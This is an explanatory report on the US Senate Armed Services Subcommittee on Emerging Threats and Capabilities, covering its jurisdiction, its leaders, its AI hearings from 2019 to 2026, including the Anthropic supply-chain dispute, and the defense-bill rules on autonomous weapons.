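# The US Senate Armed Services Subcommittee on Emerging Threats and Capabilities and its oversight of military AI and autonomy

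## What the subcommittee is, who has led it and what powers it has

The Senate Armed Services Subcommittee on Emerging Threats and Capabilities oversees most of the Department of Defense's research and technology work, along with special operations, intelligence and counterterrorism. It is one of seven subcommittees of the Senate Armed Services Committee. Each year the full committee writes the Senate's draft of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), which sets defense policy and authorizes spending. Since September 2025 the executive branch has also called the Department of Defense the Department of War.

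The subcommittee handles artificial intelligence and autonomous weapons mostly as research and technology programs. The full committee and its cybersecurity subcommittee also work on them, and individual senators write their own AI bills, so it is often hard to separate what this subcommittee has achieved from what the others have done.

### Origins

John Warner, a Virginia Republican, set up the subcommittee in January 1999, when he became chairman of the full committee. According to the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Report on the Activities of the Committee on Armed Services* (2001), he wanted it to focus the Defense Department's efforts against new threats. It was first responsible for the proliferation of weapons of mass destruction, international terrorism, information warfare and drug trafficking, as well as the equipment and research programs of US Special Operations Command.

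Warner talked most about terrorism at home. When he presented the defense bill to the Senate in May 1999, he called such terrorism the most serious problem facing the country and credited the subcommittee with valuable work on it (the Congressional Record (1999) gives the subcommittee's name as "Merging Threats"). The bill created 17 new National Guard teams, each with 22 full-time members, to help local police and hospitals after a chemical, biological or nuclear attack.

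Research was part of the subcommittee's job from the beginning, though a less visible part. Warner also gave it budget oversight of the "defense technology base", roughly the department's basic and applied research. By April 1999 the American Institute of Physics was telling scientists that this was the Senate panel that authorized much of the department's research and development (*Senate Armed Services Subcommittee on Emerging Threats and Capabilities*, 1999). The early hearings covered both threats and research. The former UN ambassador Jeane Kirkpatrick and three other witnesses testified on emerging threats on March 5 (Senate Armed Services Committee, 1999). A second committee notice lists Jacques Gansler, then the department's top official for acquisition and technology, as a witness on its science program on April 20 (Senate Armed Services Committee, 1999).

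Technology became more prominent in the subcommittee's remit after it lost responsibility for cyber security. In 2015 and 2016 the main line of its remit listed cyber security first, followed by intelligence, counterterrorism and homeland security, according to an archived copy of the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Subcommittees* page. The subcommittee very probably still had the research budget in those years, because the same page excludes the technology base from the accounts of the Airland Subcommittee, which handles Army and Air Force programs. On January 18, 2017, the full committee's chairman, John McCain, announced a separate Cybersecurity Subcommittee. It took over oversight of US Cyber Command from Emerging Threats and Capabilities, according to Inside Cybersecurity's *Senate Armed Services details role of new cybersecurity subcommittee*. By 2023 the official description of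 the subcommittee's remaining remit listed "science and technology" first.

### Jurisdiction now

The Senate Armed Services Committee's current *Subcommittees* page, which still carries the heading of the 118th Congress (2023–24), officially states what each subcommittee oversees. The page lists science and technology first among this subcommittee's subjects. The others are homeland defense, intelligence, special operations, strategic and information operations, security cooperation with other countries, and work against terrorism and weapons of mass destruction. The most important offices on its list for AI are the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering, who is the department's chief technology official, and DARPA. The subcommittee also oversees the National Security Agency, three other intelligence agencies and Special Operations Command, all possible users of AI.

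That page's entry for the subcommittee's budget accounts is almost certainly a mistake. It repeats Airland's entry word for word, including the phrase that excludes the technology base. Read literally, it would remove the accounts that Warner assigned to the subcommittee in 1999. Seapower's entry also excludes the technology base, which makes sense only if that money belongs elsewhere.

A later guide, AIP's *Senate Armed Services Committee*, describes the remit as all defense research and technology acquisition except for nuclear weapons. This is somewhat too broad, because Airland has the development budgets for Army and Air Force weapons, and Seapower has those for the Navy and Marine Corps. By the wording of the official list, an experimental DARPA drone belongs to this subcommittee, while an uncrewed Air Force fighter in development belongs to Airland and an uncrewed ship to Seapower.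 AI in the control of nuclear forces would fall to Strategic Forces. The subcommittee therefore loses jurisdiction over much of military autonomy at about the point where research becomes a weapons program.

The boundary with the Cybersecurity Subcommittee is less clear. That panel oversees cyber forces and capabilities, Cyber Command and the department's chief information officers, and its budget accounts include research on information technology. AI is software that runs on the department's networks and uses its data, so either panel can reasonably claim it. The Cybersecurity Subcommittee held its own AI hearings in April 2023 and March 2025.

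The two subcommittees also share many members. According to the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Reed, Wicker Announce SASC Subcommittee Assignments for 118th Congress*, six of the nine members of the Cybersecurity Subcommittee in 2023–24 also sat on this one, including its chair and its ranking member (the senior member from the minority party). A senator's question about AI therefore doesn't reliably show which subcommittee was at work, unless the reader knows which one held the hearing.

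### The offices and the policy it oversees

Five names come up again and again in the subcommittee's dealings with AI.

- **DARPA**, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, funds high-risk military research.
- **The JAIC**, or Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, was the department's first central AI office, which opened in 2018.
- **The CDAO**, or Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, absorbed the JAIC in 2022.
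- **The DIU**, or Defense Innovation Unit, brings commercial technology into the military.
- **Directive 3000.09** is the department's policy on autonomy in weapon systems, and it requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force.

DARPA is the only one of the four offices named in the official jurisdiction list. The subcommittee's claim to oversee the CDAO and the DIU is based on the general phrase "science and technology", which is weaker than an explicit mention.

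### How its powers work

The subcommittee, which cannot give the department orders, gets its influence from its power to ask questions and draft part of a law that the department needs every year. The department needs that law because Section 114 of Title 10 of the US Code, reprinted in the 2001 activities report, bars Congress from appropriating money for military research unless a law has specifically authorized it. Congress first applied that rule to all of the department's research in 1963.

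Work on the bill starts with hearings, most of them on the President's budget request. Officials submit written statements and then answer senators' questions in person, usually in public. In 1999 and 2000 the subcommittee held 15 hearings and meetings, as many as the Readiness Subcommittee and more than any of the other four subcommittees at the time.

After a hearing, senators can send written questions "for the record", and the department's written answers go into the published volume. Officials have time to check these answers with colleagues and lawyers, so they tend to be more exact and more guarded than spoken testimony. Senators and their staff also receive private briefings, many of them classified. The frankest exchanges may well happen there, but the briefings leave almost nothing for an outsider to examine.

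The next step is markup, the session in which a committee or subcommittee amends and approves its draft of a bill. The subcommittee marks up only the part of the NDAA within its jurisdiction. In his 1999 speech, Warner thanked each subcommittee's chairman and ranking member for "preparing the respective parts of this bill". A provision can create an office, set a deadline, forbid a use of funds, or authorize more or less money than the President requested.

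Two other tools, report language and required reports, are milder. Report language is text in the explanatory report that accompanies the bill. It is not legally binding, but officials usually follow it because the senators behind it will write another bill the next year. A required report is an order to the department to study something and tell Congress the results by a certain date, and Congress can withhold part of an office's budget until the report arrives. The number of required reports is a bad measure of influence, because they are easy for a senator to add and the department can submit one without changing what it does.

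### Where its powers end

The full committee can rewrite anything the subcommittee sends it. It holds its own markup, where members offer further amendments, and the resulting bill carries the full committee's name. The full committee has done most of this work behind closed doors, so readers often cannot tell from the public record whether a given sentence began in the subcommittee. The chairman and ranking member of the full committee also sit on every subcommittee, without a vote. The full committee, not the subcommittee, handles nominations, including that of the research under secretary, whose office the subcommittee oversees.

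After that, the bill goes through several more stages. For fiscal year 2001, the full committee and its subcommittees marked up the NDAA between May 2 and May 9, 2000. The Senate debated it for 41 hours and considered 163 amendments before passing it in July by 97 votes to 3. House and Senate negotiators worked from July 18 to October 6 to reconcile their versions. Both chambers approved the result, and the President signed it on October 30. In recent years, party leaders have often replaced the formal House-Senate conference with informal talks, which makes it even harder to trace who wanted which provisions.

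The NDAA also provides no money. According to AIP's 1999 guide, an authorization sets policy and gives a department permission to spend, while a separate appropriations bill supplies the funds. Different senators, on the Appropriations Committee, write that bill and can give an AI program less than the NDAA authorized, or nothing.

### Who has led it

The chair comes from the Senate's majority party and the ranking member from the other party. The leaders since 2017 are listed below. The 2017 names come from Defense Daily's *SASC Announces Subcommittee Chairs*, the 2019 names from the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Inhofe, Reed Announce Subcommittee Leadership, Membership*, the 2021 names from the full committee's announcement as reprinted by CBRNE Central, and the 2023 names from the roster for the 118th Congress. For 2025, Slotkin's entry in Breaking Defense's *Who's Who in Defense*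 (2025) confirms her position, and Breaking Defense has a matching entry for Ernst.

| Congress | Chair | Ranking member |
|---|---|---|
| 115th (2017–18) | Joni Ernst (R-Iowa) | Martin Heinrich (D-New Mexico) |
| 116th (2019–20) | Joni Ernst (R-Iowa) | Gary Peters (D-Michigan) |
| 117th (2021–22) | Mark Kelly (D-Arizona) | Joni Ernst (R-Iowa) |
| 118th (2023–24) | Kirsten Gillibrand (D-New York) | Joni Ernst (R-Iowa) |
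| 119th (2025–26) | Joni Ernst (R-Iowa) | Elissa Slotkin (D-Michigan) |

Ernst has held one of the two top posts for the whole decade, while the Democrats have had five leaders in five Congresses. Any institutional memory the subcommittee's leadership has on AI is therefore mostly hers and the staff's. She chaired its 2019 hearing on the department's AI programs and was chair when it returned to the subject in 2026.

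The Democrats have done most of their work on AI outside the subcommittee. Heinrich founded the Senate's AI caucus with the Ohio Republican Rob Portman in 2019, and in 2024 he and three other senators published a roadmap for AI legislation. As chairman of the Senate's homeland security committee, Peters worked with Portman to write the AI Training Act of 2022, which requires AI training for federal purchasing staff. Kelly published a plan in 2025 for a fund, paid for by AI companies, to support workers and infrastructure. Gillibrand proposed a federal data protection agency in 2021 whose remit would have included automated decisions about people. Slotkin, a former CIA analyst and Defense Department official, introduced the AI Guardrails Act in 2026 to limit the department's use of AI.

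AI is only one reason a senator might want the post. *Senator Kelly Named Chair of Armed Services Subcommittee on Emerging Threats*, the announcement from Kelly's office, emphasized the intelligence missions at Fort Huachuca, an Army base in Arizona.

### The change in January 2027

Ernst announced in September 2025 that she would not run for re-election, and her Senate term ends on January 3, 2027. The Democrat Josh Turek beat the Republican Ashley Hinson in the race for Ernst's seat (Krebs, 2026, *Democrat Josh Turek wins the Senate seat in Iowa*).

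Her party will also lose its Senate majority to the Democrats in January. Republicans held 53 of the 100 seats before the election, and the count the morning after showed Democrats gaining seven, according to *Midterms map shows Senate before and after* (Stanton and Bickerton, 2026). *U.S. Midterm Elections Augur Oversight Shift* (Arms Control Association, 2026) gives the final gain as nine. Jack Reed of Rhode Island will lead the full committee under the new majority, as he did from 2021 to 2024.

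The next chair of the subcommittee will therefore be a Democrat. Slotkin is the obvious candidate, but past appointments make her selection uncertain. When Democrats last took over the Senate, in 2021, Kelly became chair even though Peters had been the ranking member. Two years later Democrats kept their majority, but Kelly left to chair the Airland subcommittee and Gillibrand replaced him. Republicans will need a leader on the subcommittee other than Ernst for the first time since 2017.

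## Hearing transcripts: what senators asked and what officials answered

Hearings are the most public part of the subcommittee's work on AI. Four hearings, held in 2019, 2021, 2022 and 2026, cover the period from the JAIC's first months to a dispute over a commercial AI model that US forces were using in a war. These are only part of the record, as Ernst said when she opened the 2026 hearing that the subcommittee had already heard extensive testimony on threats that included China's progress in AI.

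### March 2019: three AI offices

The subcommittee's first hearing of the 116th Congress, on March 12, 2019, was about the Defense Department's AI programs. Four of its nine members attended: Ernst, Peters, Shaheen and Heinrich. The printed record, the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Artificial Intelligence Initiatives Within the Department of Defense* (2021), also contains 28 written questions and the department's answers. Five of the questions came from Mazie Hirono of Hawaii, who had not attended.

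The witnesses were Peter Highnam, the deputy director of DARPA; Michael Brown, the director of the DIU; and Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who had run the JAIC for about two months. They distinguished their roles mainly by timescale. DARPA did research that might take decades to produce results. The DIU aimed to have a prototype in the field within two years. The JAIC would then spread successful projects across the military services.

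Highnam divided the history of AI into waves. The earliest systems followed rules that people wrote by hand, as tax software does. Machine learning, which finds patterns in large amounts of data, came next. DARPA now wanted machines that could explain their conclusions and adapt to changing situations, and it had announced AI Next, a campaign worth more than $2 billion over several years. To show how fragile machine learning was in 2019, Highnam presented the senators with a picture of a panda that a trained system labeled a gibbon after someone added faint visual noise, and a stop sign that was misread as a speed limit sign because of a small sticker.

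Brown's best example was software that predicts when aircraft parts will fail. Early results suggested it could cut unscheduled maintenance on part of the E-3 radar plane by 28 percent. He also told the senators that Silicon Valley companies stayed away from defense work more often because of bad economics than because of ethical objections.

By one count, the department had 511 projects in fiscal 2018 with AI as their primary focus, and Shanahan said it was an open question whether they all served the same strategy. The services were supposed to coordinate any AI project costing more than $15 million a year with the JAIC. Heinrich asked whether they were doing so, and Shanahan answered that the arrangement was "not fully in place yet". He wrote in his prepared statement that the JAIC would not control the projects or their money. The JAIC therefore did not yet have a full picture of the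 work it was meant to coordinate, and it would have limited power over that work.

Heinrich followed up in writing about the budget. Shanahan answered that the department's $927 million request for AI consisted of $409 million for DARPA, $268 million for the JAIC and $250 million for Project Maven, which used AI to analyze drone video and other intelligence. The $927 million covered only these three major programs. The total for all AI work was classified, and he offered to supply it separately.

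Shanahan said the services didn't have enough AI specialists and that building up the supply would take decades. In his written answers, he asked Congress for relief from the federal pay cap, then $166,500, and for permission to pay retention bonuses to employees who moved between jobs inside the department. This is one of the few specific requests to Congress in the volume.

Data was a more mundane and probably more immediate obstacle. The JAIC had started with maintenance records for one type of helicopter, the H-60. Shanahan told Hirono that important entries in existing maintenance data were often missing, wrong or too coarse to train a system on, and that related systems in different services kept inconsistent records.

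Peters asked the witnesses for their biggest ethical worries. Shanahan was most concerned about how well the algorithms performed. He said department policy already governed autonomy in weapons, and that Project Maven had tested every algorithm before fielding it. Highnam named bias in training data and the use of systems without fully understanding how they could fail. Hirono asked in a written question who in the department was responsible for the ethical use of AI. Shanahan replied that developers, trainers, leaders and users would all share the responsibility. His answer gave the subcommittee no single official to hold to account, though it may accurately describe how ethics works in a large organization.

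Shaheen asked how the United States would keep China from becoming the world leader in AI by 2030, as the Chinese government planned. Brown said the answer had to be much broader than a defense strategy. He recommended federally funded research, better science education and a sense of national purpose like the one that followed Sputnik. Shaheen added immigration, arguing that it made no sense to send foreign students home as soon as they finished their degrees.

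Ernst asked whether AI could help the department pass a financial audit, which it had been struggling to do. At the hearing, Shanahan said yes, though it would be hard to decide how much to take on. In a written answer, Highnam was much more cautious, saying that AI tools could speed up an auditor's analysis but that applying the accounting knowledge an audit requires was "well beyond current AI capabilities".

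The officials made few firm commitments. Shanahan said he intended to set up proper oversight of the department's AI projects. He believed he had the legal authority he needed, but reserved the right to return in a year and say otherwise. When Heinrich asked how Congress should judge the JAIC, Shanahan suggested giving it a year to deliver some capabilities and waiting two years before asking whether it was changing the department.

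### 2021 and 2022: getting research into use

On April 21, 2021, Kelly chaired a hearing with Highnam and the heads of the Army, Navy and Air Force research organizations. AI was one of many subjects discussed. The transcript, the Senate Armed Services Committee's *To Receive Testimony on Science and Technology, Technology Maturation, and Technology Transition* (2021), also covers computer chips, small businesses and laboratory buildings at length.

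Peters asked the main technical question about AI, which was whether hostile actors could manipulate the algorithms so that commanders received false information. Highnam said that adding AI to a computer system gives attackers more ways to attack it. They can corrupt the training data, exploit knowledge of the model, or break into the computers and sensors it relies on. He said DARPA was working on defenses against all of these, but he gave no results and Peters did not ask for any. Highnam also brought up the altered stop sign again, this time as a student "party trick".

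The subcommittee did hear some evidence that the military was using an earlier hiring law. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, had added a provision to the previous year's NDAA that let the department hire AI professionals directly, without the usual federal hiring process. Major General John George said the Army was using direct hiring "liberally". He gave no figures, so it is unclear how many AI specialists the Army hired this way.

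Tim Kaine of Virginia said he worried that the full committee makes changes without later checking whether they worked. His example was the 2016 decision to split the department's top acquisition office in two, which created the research under secretary's job. He asked the witnesses whether the split had worked. George said the current arrangement worked well but that he couldn't judge the old one. Kaine asked if anyone else could compare them, and nobody answered.

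Ernst asked Highnam what Congress should change to help the department adopt new technology. He said the department had to solve the problem itself and that senators should "hold us to account". A year later, the DIU gave the senators a figure they could use to hold the department to account.

In his opening statement at the April 6, 2022, hearing on the department's support for innovation, Brown said the DIU had moved 43 commercial products from trials to the military services since 2015, eight of them in the previous six months (Senate Armed Services Committee, *Hearing to Receive Testimony on the Department of Defense's Posture*, 2022). He added that the DIU's successes amounted to less than 1 percent of the department's procurement budget. These figures are a better measure than the number of companies that had won DIU contracts, which he used in 2019, because a company can win a contract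 for a prototype that no soldier ever uses.

Brown blamed the gap partly on a buying system built for weapons. Commercial technology changes every 12 to 18 months. Because no single service owns it, the department often doesn't know which office should buy it. By his count, 11 of the department's 14 critical technologies were mainly commercial. He wanted the department to rethink how it writes requirements, signs contracts and plans budgets.

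Ernst had made a similar complaint in her opening statement. She said projects kept failing in the "valley of death", the gap between a successful prototype and a funded program, and that no budget could fix this. She blamed excessive classification, a preference for elaborate hardware, and officials who were afraid to use the faster purchasing powers Congress had given them. Stefanie Tompkins, DARPA's director, said her agency was trying to shorten the path from prototype to program by working with the DIU and using AI to run tests faster than real time.

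### May 2026: autonomous weapons and who sets the limits

By the time the subcommittee met on May 19, 2026, the department had reorganized these offices and AI was in use in combat. Emil Michael, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, now had DARPA, the DIU and the CDAO under his leadership. He testified with three civilian research officials: Chris Manning of the Army, Dave Tremper of the Navy and Janet Wolfson of the Air Force. The transcript, the Senate Armed Services Committee's *To Receive Testimony on the Science and Technology Priorities* (2026), lists seven senators as present, and Ernst was the only Republican among them. (Its title page calls the panel the "Subcommittee on Energy Threats".)

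Michael said that 1.4 million of the department's 3 million people had used its new AI platform, GenAI.mil, compared with 80,000 users of such tools before. He also told Reed that the department was making two big new requests, for computing power and for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), its organization for fielding large numbers of uncrewed systems.

Ernst said the request for DAWG would grow from $225 million to $55 billion in fiscal 2027. She supported the expansion but said policy was probably lagging behind. She said the department was combining AI targeting with autonomous munitions at a pace that Directive 3000.09 "was not designed to contemplate". She asked Michael whether the department had formally reviewed its rules in light of DAWG's growth.

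He didn't say, but he agreed that the directive "absolutely needs updating" because adversaries' capabilities were changing and the fighting with Iran had shown a need for autonomous systems that find and destroy mines. He also cited Golden Dome, the planned US missile defense system, whose space-based interceptors might have to hit a Chinese hypersonic missile within 90 seconds of its launch. He said such systems carry different levels of risk and that he expected the policy to change more often than in the past.

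Michael's examples were mostly defensive. These are the easier cases for autonomy, because a machine that destroys a mine or a missile raises fewer moral problems than one that selects people to kill. Ernst's question about AI targeting covered both. Michael also said that the department's policy office would lead the revision, but none of the witnesses came from that office. Ernst said she "absolutely" agreed with him and that oversight should not be mistaken for opposition. She did not repeat her question about a formal review or ask for a date. Michael, a senior official, had said on the record that the rules were out of date, but he did not commit the department to any particular change or say whether new rules would be tighter or looser.

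The services' research budgets were moving in a different direction from DAWG's. Manning told Reed that the Army had accepted more risk in autonomy, which in budget hearings usually means spending less, and planned to rely on commercial investment there. Wolfson said the Air Force had done the same with autonomous AI for aircraft that fly alongside crewed planes. Reed did not ask either of them how this fitted with the very large request for DAWG.

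Slotkin wanted Congress itself to write the limits. She described her bill, which would require human involvement in life-and-death decisions, let only people launch nuclear weapons, and bar the use of AI for domestic surveillance. She asked Michael how the country could keep these values and still beat a rival without such rules. He talked about staying ahead through more chips, power and capital, and through better protection against Chinese companies that copy American models, but he did not take a position on her limits.

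Slotkin returned to the point by comparing AI to nuclear weapons. The government had paid for the first atomic bomb, but private companies were building the most advanced AI. She did not think a company should decide the rules for its military use, and she thought this made it more important for Congress to set "left and right limits". She pointed out that the United States had not trusted the Soviet Union either when the two countries began to talk about arms control. Her argument was awkward for both sides of the dispute that took up much of the hearing, because Anthropic had set limits through a contract and the department wanted to use AI for any lawful purpose.

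### The argument over Anthropic

Anthropic makes the AI model Claude, which the department used on its classified networks. Earlier in 2026 the department had declared the company a supply chain risk and given its own offices 180 days to remove Claude. Slotkin said the deadline would fall in August. Peters and Slotkin objected that the department was cutting itself off from a leading American company, and brought up Mythos, a new Anthropic model with powerful hacking abilities.

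Michael told Peters that the problem was the contract, which he said prohibited the department from using Claude to manage battles, develop weapons, direct the interception of missiles or target an adversary's military infrastructure. He also said Anthropic could shut the system off if it disliked how the military was using it. Seven of the eight companies the department had approached had accepted its terms, which allowed all lawful uses, and Anthropic had refused. Peters noted that some of the contract's restrictions had never been public. The senators had not read the contract, so they could not check Michael's account during the hearing.

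Kelly challenged the legal basis for the designation. The department had used Section 3252 of Title 10, which concerns the risk that an adversary might "sabotage" or "subvert" a national security system. Yet US forces had used Claude in operations against Iran since February 28, and the department's own chief information officer had testified on March 24 that they were still using it. Kelly asked why troops were still using Claude if it was dangerous, and how the department could call its maker a subversion risk if it was safe enough to use in a war.

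Michael replied that once the department made the designation, it stopped all updates from Anthropic, and that the cloud company hosting Claude blocked any changes, so nothing could alter the system during a battle. Kelly said this meant the existing code posed no risk. Michael disagreed, because the company's restrictions might already be built into the model. The military was avoiding the uses where that could matter.

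This is a reasonable explanation of why the military could keep using Claude for a few months, but a weaker defense of the designation. A supplier whose contract rules out uses the military wants gives it a reason to find another supplier, but refusing those uses is quite different from the sabotage in the passage Kelly read out. Michael also argued that the department had become convinced Anthropic was unreliable because of the contract terms and because the company had questioned whether the military had used its software inappropriately in the raid against Nicolás Maduro of Venezuela. Kelly thought it was a bad sign if a company could be considered unreliable for asking questions.

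They also disagreed about whether the other companies' consent showed that the department's terms were reasonable. Michael said the terms could not be unreasonable because firms such as Google, Microsoft and Nvidia had agreed to them after review by their own lawyers. Kelly asked how many had signed after the break with Anthropic. Michael said all of them had, because the department had used only one provider before. He denied that what happened to Anthropic had influenced the others, except "maybe" OpenAI. The timing weakens his argument, although it doesn't show that any company signed under pressure.

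The department had been more accommodating in 2019. When Peters asked in writing why Google had withdrawn from Project Maven, Shanahan answered that every company had an "inherent right" to decide whether and how to work with the department on AI. That answer is hard to reconcile with the treatment of Anthropic, whose offense was largely to set such conditions. The cases do differ, since Google was a subcontractor that finished its work and left, while the military had come to depend on Claude.

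Ernst spoke last and said the department should have questioned the contracts' terms when it negotiated them. In effect, she accepted Michael's objection to the terms and blamed the department for signing them. She offered no view on whether the designation was lawful. Michael did not directly answer Kelly's final question, about what the department would do without Mythos. He predicted that OpenAI and Google would have similar models before the end of the year, and said he hoped to discuss with Congress how to govern their release.

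### What the officials promised to send

The dispute produced several promises of further information.

- **The contract terms.** Michael told Peters that he wanted him to see them and called this a "public commitment". Department lawyers first had to deal with nondisclosure agreements, and he said Anthropic could give its permission at any time.
- **The cost of removing Claude.** Slotkin asked the three service officials for the cost in money and capability. Manning confirmed that the Army used some Anthropic products and took the question about cost for the record. Tremper could not confirm whether the Navy used them on classified systems and offered to report back. Wolfson said the Air Force would understand the cost once it had found out where it used them.

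Slotkin told the officials that she wanted the figures in time for the NDAA markup. The Senate Armed Services Committee's transcript ends with Ernst adjourning the hearing at 4:29 p.m., so it doesn't show whether Slotkin got them or whether Peters ever saw the contract. Written answers may take a long time to become public; those from March 2019 appeared in a volume dated 2021.

Slotkin also mentioned a recent classified briefing on the AI race with China but did not describe it. Michael had already gone through Anthropic's restrictions with Peters in the senator's office. The public transcript lists them only because he repeated them at the hearing for the other members.

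## Defense bills and laws: the AI and autonomy provisions

Slotkin wanted her answers before markup because senators can use the defense bill to turn their questions into legal requirements. Such a requirement is hard to trace to the subcommittee, since an enacted section of the NDAA doesn't name its drafters.

### Tracing a provision to its author

The House Armed Services Committee published the fiscal 2027 text of its subcommittee on cyber, information technologies and innovation, so readers can compare the subcommittee's draft with the final bill. This comparison is harder in the Senate, where the committee usually publishes only the finished bill and a summary.

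The best evidence that the subcommittee wrote a provision would be its own markup text or a statement from its leaders saying so. Subject matter is weaker evidence. A section about DARPA probably passed through the subcommittee, but the full committee or a House negotiator may have written it. Other provisions are known to have come from elsewhere, and the subcommittee at most edited those.

Almost no documents show that AI provisions originated in the subcommittee. The closest evidence is the Senate Armed Services Committee's summary of its fiscal 2027 bill, which lists eight items under the heading "Emerging Threats and Capabilities". Two of them concern AI, and both are only briefings, one on using AI to detect biological threats and the other on the department's plans for AI and advanced software, including real-time audits. The second may reflect Ernst's interest, since she asked about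 AI and the department's financial audit in March 2019. The heading is imperfect evidence of a subcommittee origin, because many of the summary's headings, such as "Europe" and "Munitions", name subjects rather than subcommittees.

A section's place in the act is another rough clue to whether the subcommittee handled it. Title II covers research and development, most of which is in the subcommittee's jurisdiction. Cyber provisions have their own title, and Title X covers general matters.

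### Fiscal 2019 to fiscal 2025

Section 238 of the fiscal 2019 act, which became law in August 2018, required the Secretary of Defense to coordinate the department's AI work and to name a senior official responsible for it within a year. It also defined AI broadly, to include any artificial system that can learn from experience or perform tasks in unpredictable circumstances without much human oversight. Drafters still use that definition. The U.S. Senate's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), the full committee's fiscal 2027 defense bill, cites it in several AI sections, although the section on autonomous weapons takes its definition from a 2020 law. Section 238 is in Title II, and its subject is clearly within the subcommittee's jurisdiction, so the subcommittee probably contributed to it, although this is unproven.

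Section 1051 of the same act created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a temporary body of 15 members that had to submit its first report to the President and Congress within 180 days. Elise Stefanik, a New York Republican, had proposed the commission in a House bill. She chaired a House subcommittee that was then also called Emerging Threats and Capabilities, so it is easy to credit the Senate panel by mistake.

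The commission soon influenced defense bills. It recommended that the JAIC report to the Secretary of Defense instead of the department's chief information officer. Section 232 of the fiscal 2021 act largely followed this recommendation by putting the deputy secretary in charge of the center. Shanahan had told the subcommittee in 2019 that the JAIC would not control the services' AI projects, and a more senior boss partly remedied that weakness. But the change more likely came from the commission's recommendation than from his testimony. The direct-hiring provision in the same act came from an individual senator, Blackburn.

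Section 251 of the fiscal 2024 act requires the Secretary to notify the congressional defense committees of any change to Directive 3000.09 within 30 days. According to CSET, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, the notice must explain and justify the change. (CSET's legislation tracker lists the provision as section 266, apparently from an earlier version of the bill.) The notice comes after the change, so it gives Congress no chance to stop the change beforehand. If the department makes the revision that Michael promised in May 2026, section 251 will require it to explain what it did. The section is in Title II, and the directive is close to the subcommittee's work, but there is no public record of who drafted the section.

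Section 1066 of the fiscal 2025 act requires the Secretary to report to the defense committees each year through 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons the department has approved and deployed. The subcommittee has a weaker claim to this section because it is in Title X, among the general provisions. The final fiscal 2025 bill also dealt with a possible center of excellence for AI-enabled weapons. DefenseScoop (2024) reported that the center could set standards with industry and train staff, and that the Secretary would have 180 days to report his decision to Congress.

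### Fiscal 2026

The fiscal 2026 act, which became law in December 2025, contains many more AI provisions, and they came from several directions.

- **Section 224** directs the Secretary to establish at least one institute for research on AI in national security and defense.
- **Section 347** directs the department to bring commercial AI into its logistics.
- **Section 1532** restricts the department's use of AI from certain Chinese companies, including DeepSeek.
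- **Section 1535** creates an AI Futures Steering Committee of senior officials to write policy on advanced AI, including artificial general intelligence. The Secretary had until April 1, 2026, to set it up, and a report to Congress is due by January 31, 2027.

The legal research group LawAI considers the steering committee one of the act's most notable AI provisions, along with a requirement for a standard framework to assess the AI models the department already uses. The act also requires the department to notify Congress when it waives the weapons review in Directive 3000.09.

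Section 224 is the most likely to have passed through the subcommittee, because it concerns defense research. Section 347 is in the title on operations and maintenance, and sections 1532 and 1535 are in the cyber title. Sections 6602 and 6603, which Tech Policy Press discusses, require intelligence agencies to track how well their AI performs and to develop tests for publicly available models. These two sections belong to the annual intelligence bill, which the intelligence committees write and Congress often attaches to the NDAA, although the subcommittee oversees some of the agencies they cover.

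A provision's subject and its place in the act can suggest that it is the subcommittee's work even if it was never in a Senate committee's bill. Section 245, on biological data for AI, concerns research and sits in Title II, but GovWin IQ's *Which AI Provisions Made it into the Final FY 2026 NDAA?* lists it as new in the final act and absent from both chambers' drafts.

The early AI provisions were mostly in the research title. By fiscal 2026, some of the most important ones had moved to the cyber title, and the fiscal 2027 bill goes further in the same direction. This suggests the subcommittee's share of AI legislation is shrinking as AI turns from a research subject into something the department uses every day.

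### The fiscal 2027 rules on autonomous weapons

The full committee approved its fiscal 2027 bill by 18 votes to 9 on June 10, 2026 (Breaking Defense, 2026). A year earlier, the vote was 26 to 1 (Senate Armed Services Committee, *Fiscal Year 2026 National Defense Authorization Act*). The AI rules were not an obvious cause of the split, because the Republican majority had already accepted them into the draft.

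Section 1647 of the U.S. Senate's bill would put detailed rules for autonomous weapons into permanent law for the first time. It defines them as weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human action. The rules also cover AI used in lethal targeting, for example to confirm that a target is valid.

A weapon would need two reviews. Before prototyping or formal development, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, or someone else the Secretary designates, would have to verify that the design lets commanders exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment". They would also check that the weapon keeps to the time and area its commander intended, or stops and requests instructions, and that there are plans for realistic testing. Before fielding, a reviewer would check that trained people had shown they could use the weapon properly and that someone was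 monitoring it for changes that could make it fail. Each review would include a legal assessment. Approval would last three years and would also cover substantially similar variants.

The 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 currently requires three senior officials, including the under secretary for policy, to approve a weapon at each stage. The bill would instead leave the decision to one official, who would have to consult the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. By default that official would be the research under secretary, who also runs the department's main AI offices and so would both promote military AI and be its main reviewer.

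The phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" has never had a clear definition, as the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) points out. Section 1647 sets two levels of risk. Level 1 weapons pose little or no danger to people if they malfunction, and Level 2 weapons pose a moderate to high danger. The levels determine how much testing a weapon needs but don't specify what a human must decide.

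The section's more concrete parts would require weapons to let operators supervise them and stop an attack "at all stages during mission execution", to have a manual fallback for when an enemy jams or deceives them, and to keep records that let investigators reconstruct how they chose a target. But the bill requires all this only "to the maximum extent practicable", and it adds "when appropriate given system design" to the duties on supervision, intervention and manual control. The department could argue, for instance, that intervention isn't appropriate for an underwater drone that operates out of radio contact.

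The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, the department's independent head of weapons testing, would have to ensure that the systems work in realistic conditions against enemies who adapt. The administration's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association, so the office might not have enough staff to do this.

Section 1647 would also create a central repository for incidents, modeled on aviation's reporting systems. It would collect failures and near misses, including cases in which a system picked the wrong target but nobody fired. Records of military accidents are often classified and scattered among the services, so this may be one of the more useful provisions in practice.

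The section would prohibit the department from using AI or autonomy to decide to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, or to track or profile people in the United States in ways the Constitution forbids, except where other laws allow the activity. It would also prohibit using autonomous weapons to apply lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment", which repeats the phrase that is hardest to interpret.

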